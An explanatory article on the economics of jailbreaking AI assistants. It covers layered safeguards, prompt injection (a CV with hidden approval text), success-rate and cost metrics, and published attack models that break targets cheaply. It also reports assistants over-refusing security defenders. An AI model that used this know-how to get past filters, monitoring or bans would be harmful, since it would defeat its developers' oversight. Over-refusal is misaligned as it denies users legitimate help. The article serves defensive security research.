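# The cost of training attack models compared with the cost of hardening general AI assistants

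## What an attack model is, and what it means to harden an assistant

A general AI assistant is a widely used AI model that answers questions, writes text and code, and increasingly carries out whole tasks for its user. The best known are Claude (made by Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI) and Gemini (Google). Their developers want them to help almost anyone with almost anything, with a short list of exceptions, such as making a chemical weapon or emptying a stranger's bank account. Safeguards are the technical measures that enforce those exceptions. Hardening is any work that makes an assistant's safeguards harder to bypass, whether through further training, filters, monitoring or checks on who holds an account.

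An attack model is an AI model trained or set up to find inputs that make another model break its rules. Hardening an assistant means making it better at resisting such inputs. Both cost money, and the two costs can differ greatly. The difference affects whether a developer can safely publish a model for anyone to download, and how much protection is worth buying.

Developers also build attack models. OpenAI trained one, GPT-Red, for red-teaming, or attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find weak points before others do. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), GPT-Red sends its target a prompt, reads the reply, adjusts and tries again, dropping whatever fails. OpenAI then used GPT-Red for adversarial training of GPT-5.6, which means training the model on attacks that work against it so that it resists them and similar ones.

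Attack models in this sense are different from models that attack ordinary software. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a software-attacking model, Astra, which with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Its targets are browsers and operating systems, and the cost of such attacks is a separate subject. The two kinds of attack are connected, however, because anyone who breaks the safeguards of an assistant as capable as Astra can use it to attack software.

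### One request, five layers

Suppose a security consultant asks an assistant to check a client's payment software for flaws and write code proving that one of them is real. A thief would make much the same request. Anthropic sorts security requests to Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, into four categories, and puts this kind of code under "high-risk dual use". Professionals write such code every day. They differ from criminals in who they are and who authorised the work, but the assistant can't see either from the request.

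A developer can start by checking the account. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it rates as higher risk, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes two tiers of looser access for security workers in the company's Daybreak programme. An account check fails when an impostor passes it or when an honest person lacks the right papers. The developer may also have no way to check some facts. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from two of its models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the company suspended access for everybody because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

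The input filter comes next. It is usually a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts requests into allowed and blocked. It can miss a harmful request or block a harmless one, and the developer can move the boundary to make one kind of mistake less common, but the other then becomes more common. Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of requests that are probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Our consultant's request may well fall in that band. On Fable 5, the blocked request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice.

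If the request passes, it reaches the assistant itself, whose training includes many examples of requests to decline. These trained refusals are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. No set of examples covers everything people might type, so the assistant may answer a harmful request that is unlike any of them. It may also refuse a harmless request that resembles them, which is called over-refusal and leaves legitimate users without the help they asked for.

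An output filter then checks the draft answer. It can catch harm that was not apparent in the question, but it is a classifier as well and makes the same two mistakes. It has a further blind spot if it works on one conversation at a time, since some misuse shows up only across several. (OpenAI worked on this for Astra.)

All of that happens while the user waits. Monitoring comes later, when staff and automated systems search records for patterns of misuse, close accounts and repair the other layers. It typically fails by being too late, because the thief may already have the code. It also depends on keeping records. Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5, and conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the change carries "real costs" with customers.

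Developers call this arrangement defence in depth. No layer has to be perfect if an attacker must get through all of them. OpenAI adds in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, so a later barrier can still hold after an earlier one fails. If the input filter, the trained refusals and the output filter each let through one harmful request in ten, and their mistakes were independent, only one request in a thousand would pass all three. But their mistakes are probably correlated, since one company builds the layers, often from similar data. Attackers also look specifically for inputs that every layer misses.

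### Jailbreaks, injections and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes it as a kind of direct prompting attack. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, put the idea formally. Let *M* be the safeguarded model and *P*<sub>harm</sub> a request that it would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation *T* to the request and submits the result:

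*P*<sub>j</sub> = *T*(*P*<sub>harm</sub>), which produces the response *R* = *M*(*P*<sub>j</sub>).

The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(*R*, *P*<sub>harm</sub>) = true, where the judge is a person or program that decides whether the response fulfils the harmful purpose. The judge compares the response with the original request, not the rewritten one, so an attack fails if it changes the request so much that the model answers a different, harmless question.

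Unlike most jailbreaks, which work on a single request, a universal jailbreak can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain. It matters far more for costs, because the attacker pays for it once and spreads the expense over many uses. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe and distinguishes it from the one-off case in which a model says something toxic. Definitions of "most" vary. The nonprofit FAR.AI, whose *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by the strength of their safeguards, requires a universal jailbreak to succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic set a higher bar in a contest described in its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where a single method had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden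 questions. A method that managed eight would be universal under FAR.AI's rule but not under Anthropic's, so two prices for "a universal jailbreak" may not be prices for the same thing.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much harm they make possible. Anthropic's draft severity scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The industry is still settling on a common scale, and Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in November 2026. Because Anthropic's scale compares jailbreaks with existing tools, a jailbreak's score can fall as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw that became public in December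 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

In prompt injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker is a third party who plants text in something the model will process. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, and an applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. He argues that database software can keep instructions and data strictly apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in way to separate what its user wants from what a stranger wrote. He therefore doubts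 that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

The usual measure of these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which the attack works. Counting by attempt and counting by request can give very different results. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for example, the company Gray Swan reports the chance of a break within one attempt. A defence that an attack breaks once in a hundred tries looks strong on a per-attempt measure, yet an attacker who can make a hundred independent tries has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Xu and colleagues object more broadly that a single rate doesn't show whether an attack works reliably from one run to the next or whether it transfers, meaning that it also succeeds against models other than the one its author developed it on. The rate also doesn't account for money, which requires measures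 such as the cost ratio (the defender's spending divided by what a successful attacker must spend) and the scaling slope (the percentage rise in the attacker's required spending for each one per cent rise in the defender's).

### What the attacker can get hold of

What an attacker can do depends largely on whether they have the model's weights or can only send it prompts. Anyone can download, run and alter open weights, whereas closed weights stay on the developer's servers and outsiders use the model through an app or a paid API.

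In security research, a black-box attacker can only send inputs to a model and read its answers. They still learn something from every refusal, and may practise on a different model first. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can inspect its internal workings while searching for an input that breaks it. NIST notes that this knowledge allows more powerful attacks.

Someone who downloads the weights can also run the model without four of the five layers that our consultant's request passed through (the account check, the two filters and the monitoring), because those run on the developer's own systems. The fifth layer, trained refusals, is part of the model itself, but Davies points out that people who can manipulate the weights directly can remove any guardrails. An attacker with open weights may therefore not need a clever prompt at all. Xu and colleagues leave this kind of tampering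 out of their survey, so the white-box attackers they cover are still searching for prompts.

Developers have access to their own closed models that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that the company trained against its own web-browsing assistant. The attack model could use the assistant's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders. An outsider would therefore most likely have to spend more than OpenAI did to get the same result.

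### Why the two jobs differ in kind

An attack model needs only one skill, so it doesn't matter if training it to break assistants ruins its French or its arithmetic. It can also fail most of the time, because for many purposes one success is enough. Xu and colleagues suggest that research on attacks has run so far ahead of research on defences partly because an attacker needs to find only a single path.

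An assistant has to resist attacks in every language, topic and format its users might choose, while remaining useful. Anthropic's work on classifiers shows part of the difficulty. The rules have to allow recipes for mustard but forbid recipes for mustard gas, so the company generated training examples of both allowed and forbidden content, translated them into different languages, and added harmless questions to limit over-refusal. The job grows when the assistant works outside the conversation. One that browses the web for its user may encounter hostile text in any email, calendar invitation, shared document or web page, and OpenAI observes that the generality that makes the product useful also widens the risk.

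Refusals alone are therefore not enough to measure hardening, because a model that refused everything would be perfectly secure but useless. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that scores models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, including when the person asking uses common adversarial techniques. Axios reported that the leading models were often refusing requests from many security defenders, whose work the developers say they want to support.

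The defender has advantages too. It knows how its safeguards work, usually has far more computing power than its attackers, and can protect every user at once with a single repair. It can also penalize failed attacks. Anthropic points out that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly set off its classifiers and investigate them more closely, so an attacker who needs a hundred tries may lose the account long before then. Attackers can fail most freely when they work on a private copy of the weights, because they have no account to lose.

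### Who attacks, and with what

Attackers and defenders both need compute, data and skilled labour. Attackers use compute, or processor time, to train and run an attack model, and they also pay for it indirectly through fees for querying the target. Defenders use compute to train the assistant and to check requests with a filter. The data for an attacker consists of past attacks and harmful requests, while a defender needs all of those plus a large number of harmless requests. Skilled labour includes the people who design attacks, write the rules, label examples and investigate incidents.

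Attackers have very different amounts of these resources. Hobbyists have time and curiosity, and can pick up ready-made techniques from public forums. FAR.AI separates a low-effort attacker, who runs an existing toolkit, from an expert who uses each result to improve the attack. Criminals want a return on their money, so they should go elsewhere, quite possibly to a weaker model, if an attack costs too much. ITPro reports that OpenAI has described criminals' attempts to automate malware campaigns with its models, and that the company bans accounts over suspicious activity. States can commit the most of every resource. They may also try to steal the weights of a closed model, which would give them white-box rather than black-box access.

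Other attackers have permission. Developers employ their own testers, hire outside specialists, and open their systems to government teams such as Davies's and to members of the public who compete for prizes. These testers supply most of the public evidence about what an attack costs, but they work under different conditions from criminals. In a public trial in February 2025, Anthropic used an automated grader to show participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. A real attacker would have had to follow the answer's instructions to find that out.

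## Ways to measure who pays less

People who say that attack is cheaper than defence may be comparing what the two sides have spent so far, how fast their costs are rising, what an attacker pays for each success, or what an attacker pays for each dollar of damage. The same contest can favour the attacker on one measure and the defender on another.

The cost ratio is the amount a developer has spent on hardening so far divided by the cost of the cheapest successful attack. If the developer has spent $1 million and the attack costs $1,000, the ratio is 1,000. The scaling slope describes how that ratio changes as budgets grow. At a slope of exactly 1, the attacker's required spending grows in proportion to the defender's and the ratio stays the same. Below 1, the ratio rises. Above 1, the attacker's required spending grows faster than the defender's and the ratio falls, so a developer with a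 very poor ratio today can still have good prospects.

An attacker deciding whether to go ahead would care more about the cost per breach, the average price of getting the assistant to fulfil one harmful request. Dividing that price by the damage one breach does gives the cost per unit of harm. The developer can similarly divide what it spends on hardening by the damage the hardening prevents.

### What each side pays

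An attacker pays once to build an attack and again each time they use it. The average cost of a breach is

*F*/*n* + *c*/*p*

where *F* is the cost of building the attack, *n* the number of breaches the attacker gets out of it, *c* the cost of one attempt and *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, the attacker needs twenty attempts on average and pays 20*c* for each breach. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance, whatever happened before it.

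*TRACE* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over a whole conversation, shows how to get *c*/*p* from test results. If testers try *N* harmful requests and spend an average of *b* on each, they spend *Nb* in total and achieve *N* × ASR breaches, where ASR is the attack success rate, so each breach costs *b*/ASR. The paper then divides the cost per breach on a defended model by the cost on the same model without the defence. A result of 10 means the defence made breaches ten times as expensive, but this ratio leaves out the cost of the defence itself.

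Attacks can differ enormously in how many tokens (word fragments) they use, which success rates alone don't measure. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier studies judged attacks only by success rate. They ran thirteen attacks against a small Llama model and counted the tokens each one used, with averages ranging from about 900 to 444,000. The attack that used the most tokens had the highest success rate, 97 per cent, while the one that used the fewest worked 57.5 per cent of the time. Dividing tokens by success rate gives roughly 458,000 tokens per breach for the first attack and 1,500 for the second, a difference of about 300 times.

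With a universal jailbreak, *n* can be so large that *F*/*n* is close to zero. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimate the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. They multiply the price of one attempt by the number of attempts needed to test each candidate and the number of candidates the search must test. The result is part of *F* for anyone who then uses the jailbreak. Because the estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's search tools, they offer it for comparing models, not as an absolute price. Where the search found nothing, they give a statistical lower bound, and the true cost could be far higher.

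The defender's bill over a given period has three parts:

*H* + *rV* + *wqV*

Here *H* is the fixed cost of hardening, *V* the number of requests the assistant receives, *r* the running cost of checking one request, *q* the share of requests it wrongly refuses and *w* the average loss from a wrong refusal. A filter has to check every request, so *rV* grows with the assistant's popularity even if the number of attackers stays the same. Users bear much of the loss from wrong refusals, *wqV*, and it may never appear in the developer's accounts. It is also easy to miss in testing. Xu and colleagues measure lost usefulness by the change in a model's scores on ordinary tasks such as maths and logic, but a defence could leave those scores unchanged and still refuse every request from security consultants.

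Hardening can raise the cost of a breach in several ways. A better filter lowers *p*, closing accounts raises *c*, and a quick repair lowers *n* because an attack that someone has already paid for stops working sooner. The developer may also have to pay much of its fixed costs again for its next model.

### An invented example

All the figures in this table are made up. They describe a year in which a thief uses an assistant for fraud until the developer finds and repairs the flaw.

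| Invented figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Fixed cost of hardening | $10 million |
| Requests in the year | 1 billion |
| Cost of checking one request | half a cent |
| Requests wrongly refused | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss from one wrong refusal | $5 |
| Damage that hardening prevents | $30 million |
| Cost of building the attack | $40,000 |
| Cost of one attempt | $5 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1 in 20 |
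| Breaches before the repair | 400 |
| Thief's gain from one breach | $150 |
| Victims' loss from one breach | $2,000 |

The developer's costs total $20 million, of which $10 million is fixed, $5 million comes from filtering, and $5 million comes from over-refusal. The thief's first breach costs $40,100. The cost ratio is therefore about 500, which appears to give the thief a large advantage.

Suppose the developer spends 10 per cent more the following year, and the price of a first breach rises by 20 per cent. The scaling slope is 2, which favours the developer, but the developer is spending $2 million more and the thief only about $8,000 more. If the slope stayed at 2, the two sides' costs would be equal only once the developer had raised its spending 500-fold, to about $10 billion.

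The cost per breach also favours the developer. Over 400 breaches it averages $200, half for building the attack and half for the attempts, while each breach brings in only $150. A thief who foresaw this wouldn't start. But one who had already built the attack would carry on, because the $40,000 building cost is already spent and each further breach costs $100. The thief breaks even at 800 breaches, so the developer's advantage depends on repairing the flaw before then.

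A saboteur who doesn't care about income would judge the same figures by the damage done. At $200 a breach, the saboteur pays 10 cents for each dollar of damage, while the developer pays 67 cents for each dollar of damage it prevents. The saboteur pays less, but hardening is still worthwhile because it costs less than the damage it prevents.

### Work factor

Security engineers call the effort needed to break a system its work factor, and they compare it with the resources of a likely attacker. The 456,976 possible four-letter passwords may be enough to stop someone typing guesses by hand, but a computer that tests a million a second can try them all in under half a second. Cryptographers use the same idea when they rate a cipher at 128 bits, meaning that breaking it should take about 2<sup>128</sup> operations.

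Nobody can calculate the minimum cost of a successful attack on a language model. Guessing passwords takes a predictable amount of work, but an attacker looking for an unknown flaw may find it in an hour or never. Testers can only measure the cost of known attacks, and someone may later find a cheaper one. A measured cost is therefore an upper limit on what a well-informed attacker would have to spend.

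Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply the work factor to jailbreaks by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a processor performs. They argue that a defender should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not necessarily impossible. They use the standard approximation that a model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* operations to process *L* tokens. The attacker's total includes the operations used by the target model, any attack model, and the AI model that serves as judge. They report totals in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations.

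An attack gets up to ten attempts at each harmful request and stops when one succeeds. For a series of limits between one and ten attempts, the researchers plot the share of requests broken against the average compute used per request, which gives a risk-compute curve. From the curve they read the compute needed to reach 50% risk, meaning the average at which the attack has broken at least half the requests. If an attack doesn't break half the requests within ten attempts at each, they record this figure as infinite. The average includes requests the attack failed to break, so the compute per broken request at that point is up to twice as high.

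The researchers tested three attacks on ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. One attack needs the target's weights because it guides its search with gradients calculated from them. Another has an attack model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third applies ready-made templates. The harmful requests came from two standard benchmarks, 200 from HarmBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, and the researchers ran every combination with ten random seeds.

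### Where success rate and cost disagree

The clearest comparison is between Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a version of it with extra safety training. The two are the same size, so a difference in cost comes mostly from how many attempts an attack needs.

| Attack | Benchmark | Success rate before → after | TFLOPs to reach 50% risk before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
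| Gradient | HarmBench | 36% → 67% | never → 189.0 |
| Rewriting | HarmBench | 98% → 75% | 31.3 → 44.8 |
| Template | HarmBench | 86% → 83% | 21.2 → 24.5 |
| Gradient | JailbreakBench | 28% → 63% | never → 233.3 |
| Rewriting | JailbreakBench | 96% → 74% | 37.6 → 59.1 |
| Template | JailbreakBench | 83% → 84% | 24.2 → 29.4 |

On JailbreakBench, safety training appears not to have reduced the template attack's success rate, which rose by one point (well within the margin of error). But the attack needed 21 per cent more compute to reach 50% risk.

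Safety training made the model do worse on both measures against the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest this happened because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, while the gradient attack finds strings of tokens unlike anything in that training. A developer who tested only the rewriting attack would have reported that the training worked.

The two measures also rank some pairs of different models in opposite order. On HarmBench, the gradient attack succeeds less often against the safety-trained Qwen3-4B than against the larger Qwen2.5-7B (67% against 73%), but it needs less than half as much compute to reach 50% risk (189 TFLOPs against 400). Much of that gap is due to size, because running a model with seven billion parameters takes about 1.75 times as much compute as running one with four billion, even if it is no harder to attack. Size may also explain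 much of one of the paper's main findings, that the gradient attack needed 20 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest, since the largest is about 15 times the size.

Averages over all requests can also mislead. On HarmBench, breaking the safety-trained Qwen3-4B with templates took about five times as much compute for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest. For cybercrime, the attacker gained more per unit of compute than before the safety training. If a successful cybercrime request does more damage than a successful harassment request, the compute needed per unit of harm may have fallen even though the average compute per breach rose.

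The curves also show where further spending stops helping. When the researchers developed gradient attacks on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, the success rate on HarmBench rose quickly and then levelled off at 15 per cent. The formula *c*/*p* does not work in such a case. It implies that an attacker can break any request by paying for about seven attempts, but the attacks succeed early on some requests and keep failing on the others.

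### What a count of computing leaves out

Computing cost very little in these experiments. A gradient run took between 3 and 10 hours on a single graphics processor for 200 requests, which is at most three minutes per request, or five cents at an assumed rental price of a dollar an hour. An afternoon of human labour preparing the attack would have cost far more. Ehghaghi and colleagues call their measure a proxy for effort, and it works best for comparing automated attacks that need little human help.

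The count can also include compute that an attacker wouldn't need. By the paper's formula, the smallest Qwen2.5 model needs at most about 0.3 TFLOPs to write an answer of typical length. Ten such answers take about 3 TFLOPs, but the paper reports 8.2 TFLOPs for reaching 50% risk with templates. Most of that presumably went to running the judge, and an attacker could read the answers instead. The judge accounts for a smaller share of the compute against larger targets, which probably helps explain why templates need only 2.8 times as much compute against the largest Qwen2.5 model as against the smallest.

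A count of FLOPs leaves out the cost of bans. Suppose the developer closes the invented thief's account after one attempt in ten, on average, and a new account costs $50. Each attempt then costs $10 instead of $5, and the average cost per breach rises from $200 to $300, although the number of FLOPs stays the same.

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to account for this by counting calls to the target model, since each call gives the defender another chance to notice. A failed attack scores 0 on their metric. A successful one scores

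1 − 0.2 × (*K*/*N*)<sup>2</sup>

where *K* is the number of calls after the first and *N* is the most that the attack may make. A success on the first call scores 1, and one that uses up the whole allowance scores 0.8. They applied the metric to three attacks on three open-weight models with seven billion parameters each. A gradient attack lost between 7.0 and 8.7 percentage points, a rewriting attack between 3.4 and 12, and an attack that makes only one attempt lost nothing.

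The idea is sound, but the numbers depend heavily on the penalty of 0.2, which Menon and Cheng chose without measuring how often a real system detects an attack. Against Mistral-7B, the rewriting attack scored 31 per cent before the discount and the single attempt scored 25. The discount lowered the rewriting attack's score to 24.8, just below the single attempt's, but a penalty of 0.19 would have kept it higher. The rewriting attack also used all twenty of its rounds every time, so each success received the full discount and the metric could not distinguish quick successes from slow ones.

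Assuming a fixed chance of detection per call would give quite different results. If each call carried a 1 per cent risk of a ban, an attacker would avoid a ban over 20 calls 82 per cent of the time, but over 250 calls only 8 per cent of the time. Menon and Cheng's metric lowers the score by at most a fifth in either case, because it measures each attack against its own limit.

### Miscounted successes

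Calculating the cost per breach requires an accurate count of breaches. Researchers usually leave the counting to software because there are thousands of answers to check. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how unreliable this can be. They ran eight attacks on three open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways. One attack, which translates requests into languages with little training data, had a success rate of 96.0 per cent when judged by a program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", 62.7 per cent when judged by a classifier trained on human preferences, and 2.7 per cent when judged by an AI that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing.

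On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English and contained neither a refusal nor any help. In the cost formula, the difference between 96.0 and 2.7 per cent changes *c*/*p* by a factor of 36.

Automated judges can also miss real breaches, which makes a model look more expensive to attack than it is. Timm and colleagues compared their judge with human verdicts on 600 answers. In biology it had no false positives but missed 21 of the 61 answers (34.4 per cent) that people had marked as successful jailbreaks. They argue that such errors don't change how models compare with one another. But the errors could greatly affect the count of universal jailbreaks, because of FAR.AI's 75 per cent threshold. If the judge consistently missed successes at that 34.4 per cent rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 66 per cent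 and fall below the threshold.

### Comparing figures from different papers

Even with a perfect judge, success rates from two papers may reflect different amounts of effort. *Fair ASR* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks use the same requests and judges for every attack but often let each attack keep its own search settings, so one attack may get many more tries than another. The paper's remedy is to give every attack the same number of calls to the target.

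Nguyen and colleagues show how much this can matter. On the model Vicuna, an attack called DeepInception succeeded on 32 per cent of requests with one answer per request, while a rewriting attack succeeded on 64 per cent with up to 25. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five answers per request, DeepInception rose to 66 per cent and the rewriting attack fell to 16 per cent. They had also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

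Two attacks that make the same number of calls to the target can require different resources. An attack may do most of its computing on the attacker's own machines or call other models for help, and a shared limit on calls to the target doesn't cover either. A FLOP count includes this computing but doesn't reflect the risk that a call could get an account closed. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting success, severity and resources separately rather than combining them into a single score.

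The researchers also recommend a baseline that few studies include: repeatedly sending the original request without any attack. Llama 2, an older model from Meta, answered none of the 50 harmful requests when each was sent once. When each was sent 100 times at an ordinary setting, the strictest judge found at least one harmful answer for half of them, and an informal check by hand found one for about 42 per cent. An attack that takes 100 attempts to reach a 50 per cent success rate on such a model may therefore do no better than repeating the request, in which case the money spent building it was wasted.

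## What it costs to build and use an attack model

An attack model has to do better than sending the same request a hundred times. To build one that does, a developer must pay for a starting model, computing time for training, a target to practise on, a judge to tell successes from failures, examples or tasks to learn from, and people to do the work. Two published studies give enough detail for rough estimates of most of these costs. The computing for a finished attack model costs a few hundred dollars at most, and nearly all the remaining cost is labour.

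*David vs. Goliath* (Nellessen and Kachman, 2026) and *Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) both started with free, open-weight models of about seven billion parameters. Both trained a small set of added parameters and left the original ones unchanged, which takes much less memory than retraining the whole model. This was possible because the attack model had only one narrow task to learn.

Nellessen and Kachman used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. Their training run took 39 hours on four A100s (data-centre graphics processors made by Nvidia), or about 156 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 to $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $156 to $468.

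Most of that time went on practice attempts. One processor updated the attack model while the other three generated the attempts it learned from, about 118,000 over 460 training steps. These attempts cost nothing extra because the target was an open model running on the researchers' own machines. The same number of attempts against a commercial assistant would have cost between $1,200 and $5,900, assuming one to five cents each, and the developer could have noticed any of them.

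The judge cost little to run because the researchers chose a task whose outcome software can check instantly. The target was an office assistant with access to email, banking and similar tools, and an attack succeeded only if the assistant carried out a forbidden action or gave away protected data. If the target had produced written answers instead, a person or another AI would have had to read each one to decide whether it was harmful. The researchers also added an AI judge that gave partial credit, but the automatic check was enough for most of the result, since the success rate was 58.5 per cent without the AI judge and 67.0 per cent with it.

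Ntais spent labour where Nellessen and Kachman spent computing. The training data were 529 harmful requests, each paired with an attack that Ntais had drafted by hand and tested. Ntais doesn't report GPU-hours, but they are easy to estimate. The pairs average about 150 tokens and the training went through them nine times, which makes 714,000 tokens. By the accounting that Ehghaghi and colleagues use, training on a token takes about three times as many operations as processing it, so the total is

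6 × 7 billion parameters × 714,000 tokens ≈ 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations.

Assuming a processor sustains 100 trillion operations a second, it would finish the run in five minutes. Even if the real run was twenty times less efficient, it would have cost about $5.

### What the training achieved

Training raised the success rate of Nellessen and Kachman's attack model from 1.7 to 67.0 per cent on 41 unfamiliar tasks, and cut the mean number of attempts before a first success from 52.3 to 1.3. The improvement is real, but the choice of tasks exaggerates it. The researchers picked tasks on which the untrained model succeeded at most 6 per cent of the time, which partly explains the low starting rate. The mean number of attempts also covers only tasks that the attacker solved at least once, so the figures before and after training are for different sets of tasks.

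The target, Qwen2.5-32B, was also poorly defended. This open model from 2024 had only its trained refusals, an instruction to be vigilant and the option of ending a suspicious conversation, with no filters or account checks. Against GPT-5 Nano, Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the trained attacker succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, compared with between 1.2 and 3.3 per cent for the untrained version. In training, the attacker had evidently learned to exploit the weaknesses of only one kind of model.

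Ntais's attack model succeeded on 81.0 per cent of 200 unfamiliar requests to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. GPT-OSS-20B answered only 1.5 per cent of the same requests when they were unaltered. This target, too, probably had no defence beyond its trained refusals, and Ntais had trained the attack model only on examples that worked against it. The same attacks succeeded 33.0 per cent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model.

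### A price range

Neither study reports how long the work took, so the labour figures in this table are assumed, at a rate of $50 an hour. For the reinforcement-learning project, the table assumes 160 to 480 hours of work and four to nine trial runs before the final one. For the project that trained its model on examples, it assumes 5 to 15 minutes to write and check each example, plus 40 to 80 hours for everything else.

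| Part of the cost | Reinforcement learning | Learning from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $0 | $0 |
| Final training run | $156–468 | up to $5 |
| Trial runs | $624–4,212 | up to $50 |
| Queries to the target | within the training runs | $5–21 |
| Judge | within the training runs | within the labour |
| Writing examples | none | $2,200–6,600 |
| Other labour | $8,000–24,000 | $2,000–4,000 |
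| Total | about $9,000–29,000 | about $4,000–11,000 |

Labour makes up more than four fifths of every total, so an error in the price of a GPU-hour would barely change the totals. A student working unpaid could build either model for only the price of the computing. A criminal who had to hire a specialist might pay several times the top of the range.

Only the first builder pays these costs. The trained models from both studies are public, so the next user needs only a computer that can run a seven-billion-parameter model. Spread over 1,000 breaches, even the highest total in the table adds less than $30 to the cost of each.

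### When training is worth the money

An attacker can also instruct an ordinary open model to attack, and has little reason to do more against weak targets. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed half an hour to an hour on one graphics processor to run their rewriting or template attack on 200 requests. At $3 an hour, that costs at most 1.5 cents per request. The attacks succeeded on more than three quarters of the requests against most of the small open models they tested.

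Against a harder target, whether training is worthwhile depends on the price of an attempt. An attacker needs about 59 attempts per breach at a success rate of 1.7 per cent and about 1.5 at 67.0 per cent, so training saves roughly 57 attempts per breach. If an attempt costs one cent, training saves 57 cents per breach, and a $9,000 attack model pays for itself after nearly 16,000 breaches. If an attempt costs $5, because a failed attempt can get the attacker's account banned, training saves $287 per breach and the model pays for itself after 32. Training is therefore most attractive against a developer that watches closely and bans quickly, but that developer's model is probably also one of the hardest to train against, since the practice attempts would get accounts closed too.

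Even models that were not trained to attack can breach frontier models, the most capable ones on sale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of Anthropic's models with 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults and copyright infringement to malware. The attackers were uncensored open-weight models with 27 or 32 billion parameters, running on local hardware with no human expert involved. An answer counted as a breach only if at least four of five AI judges, each from a different company, rated it harmful.

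| Kind of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapts to the target's replies | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One rewritten request, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations of the request | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

Franco gives no dollar figures, but the middle row can be converted because it involves one query per request. At an assumed five cents a query, a breach would cost 66 cents on Fable 5.1 (13 queries on average), $1.67 on Opus 4.8 (33 queries) and about $12 on Fable 5 (237 queries). These are prices for a breach of any kind, not for a particular answer that an attacker wants. On Fable 5, the adaptive attack produced only four confirmed breaches in cybersecurity, a rate of 0.6 per cent. Franco also tested the models without the filters and monitoring that a developer may add, and these would raise the price.

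The newest model, Fable 5.1, did worst in both rows that include it, perhaps partly because Franco attacked it with a newer attack model than the other two. Rerunning Fable 5 with the same attacker would show how much that matters. Fable 5's good result against the adaptive attack can be explained by its empty replies. It gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1 per cent of the adaptive and single-rewrite attempts, compared with 91.0 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among adaptive attempts that got a reply, the attack success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7 per cent for Fable 5 and 10.1 per cent for Opus 4.8. Among single rewrites that got a reply, the rates were 0.7 and 3.1 per cent, so Fable 5 was harder to fool with that attack.

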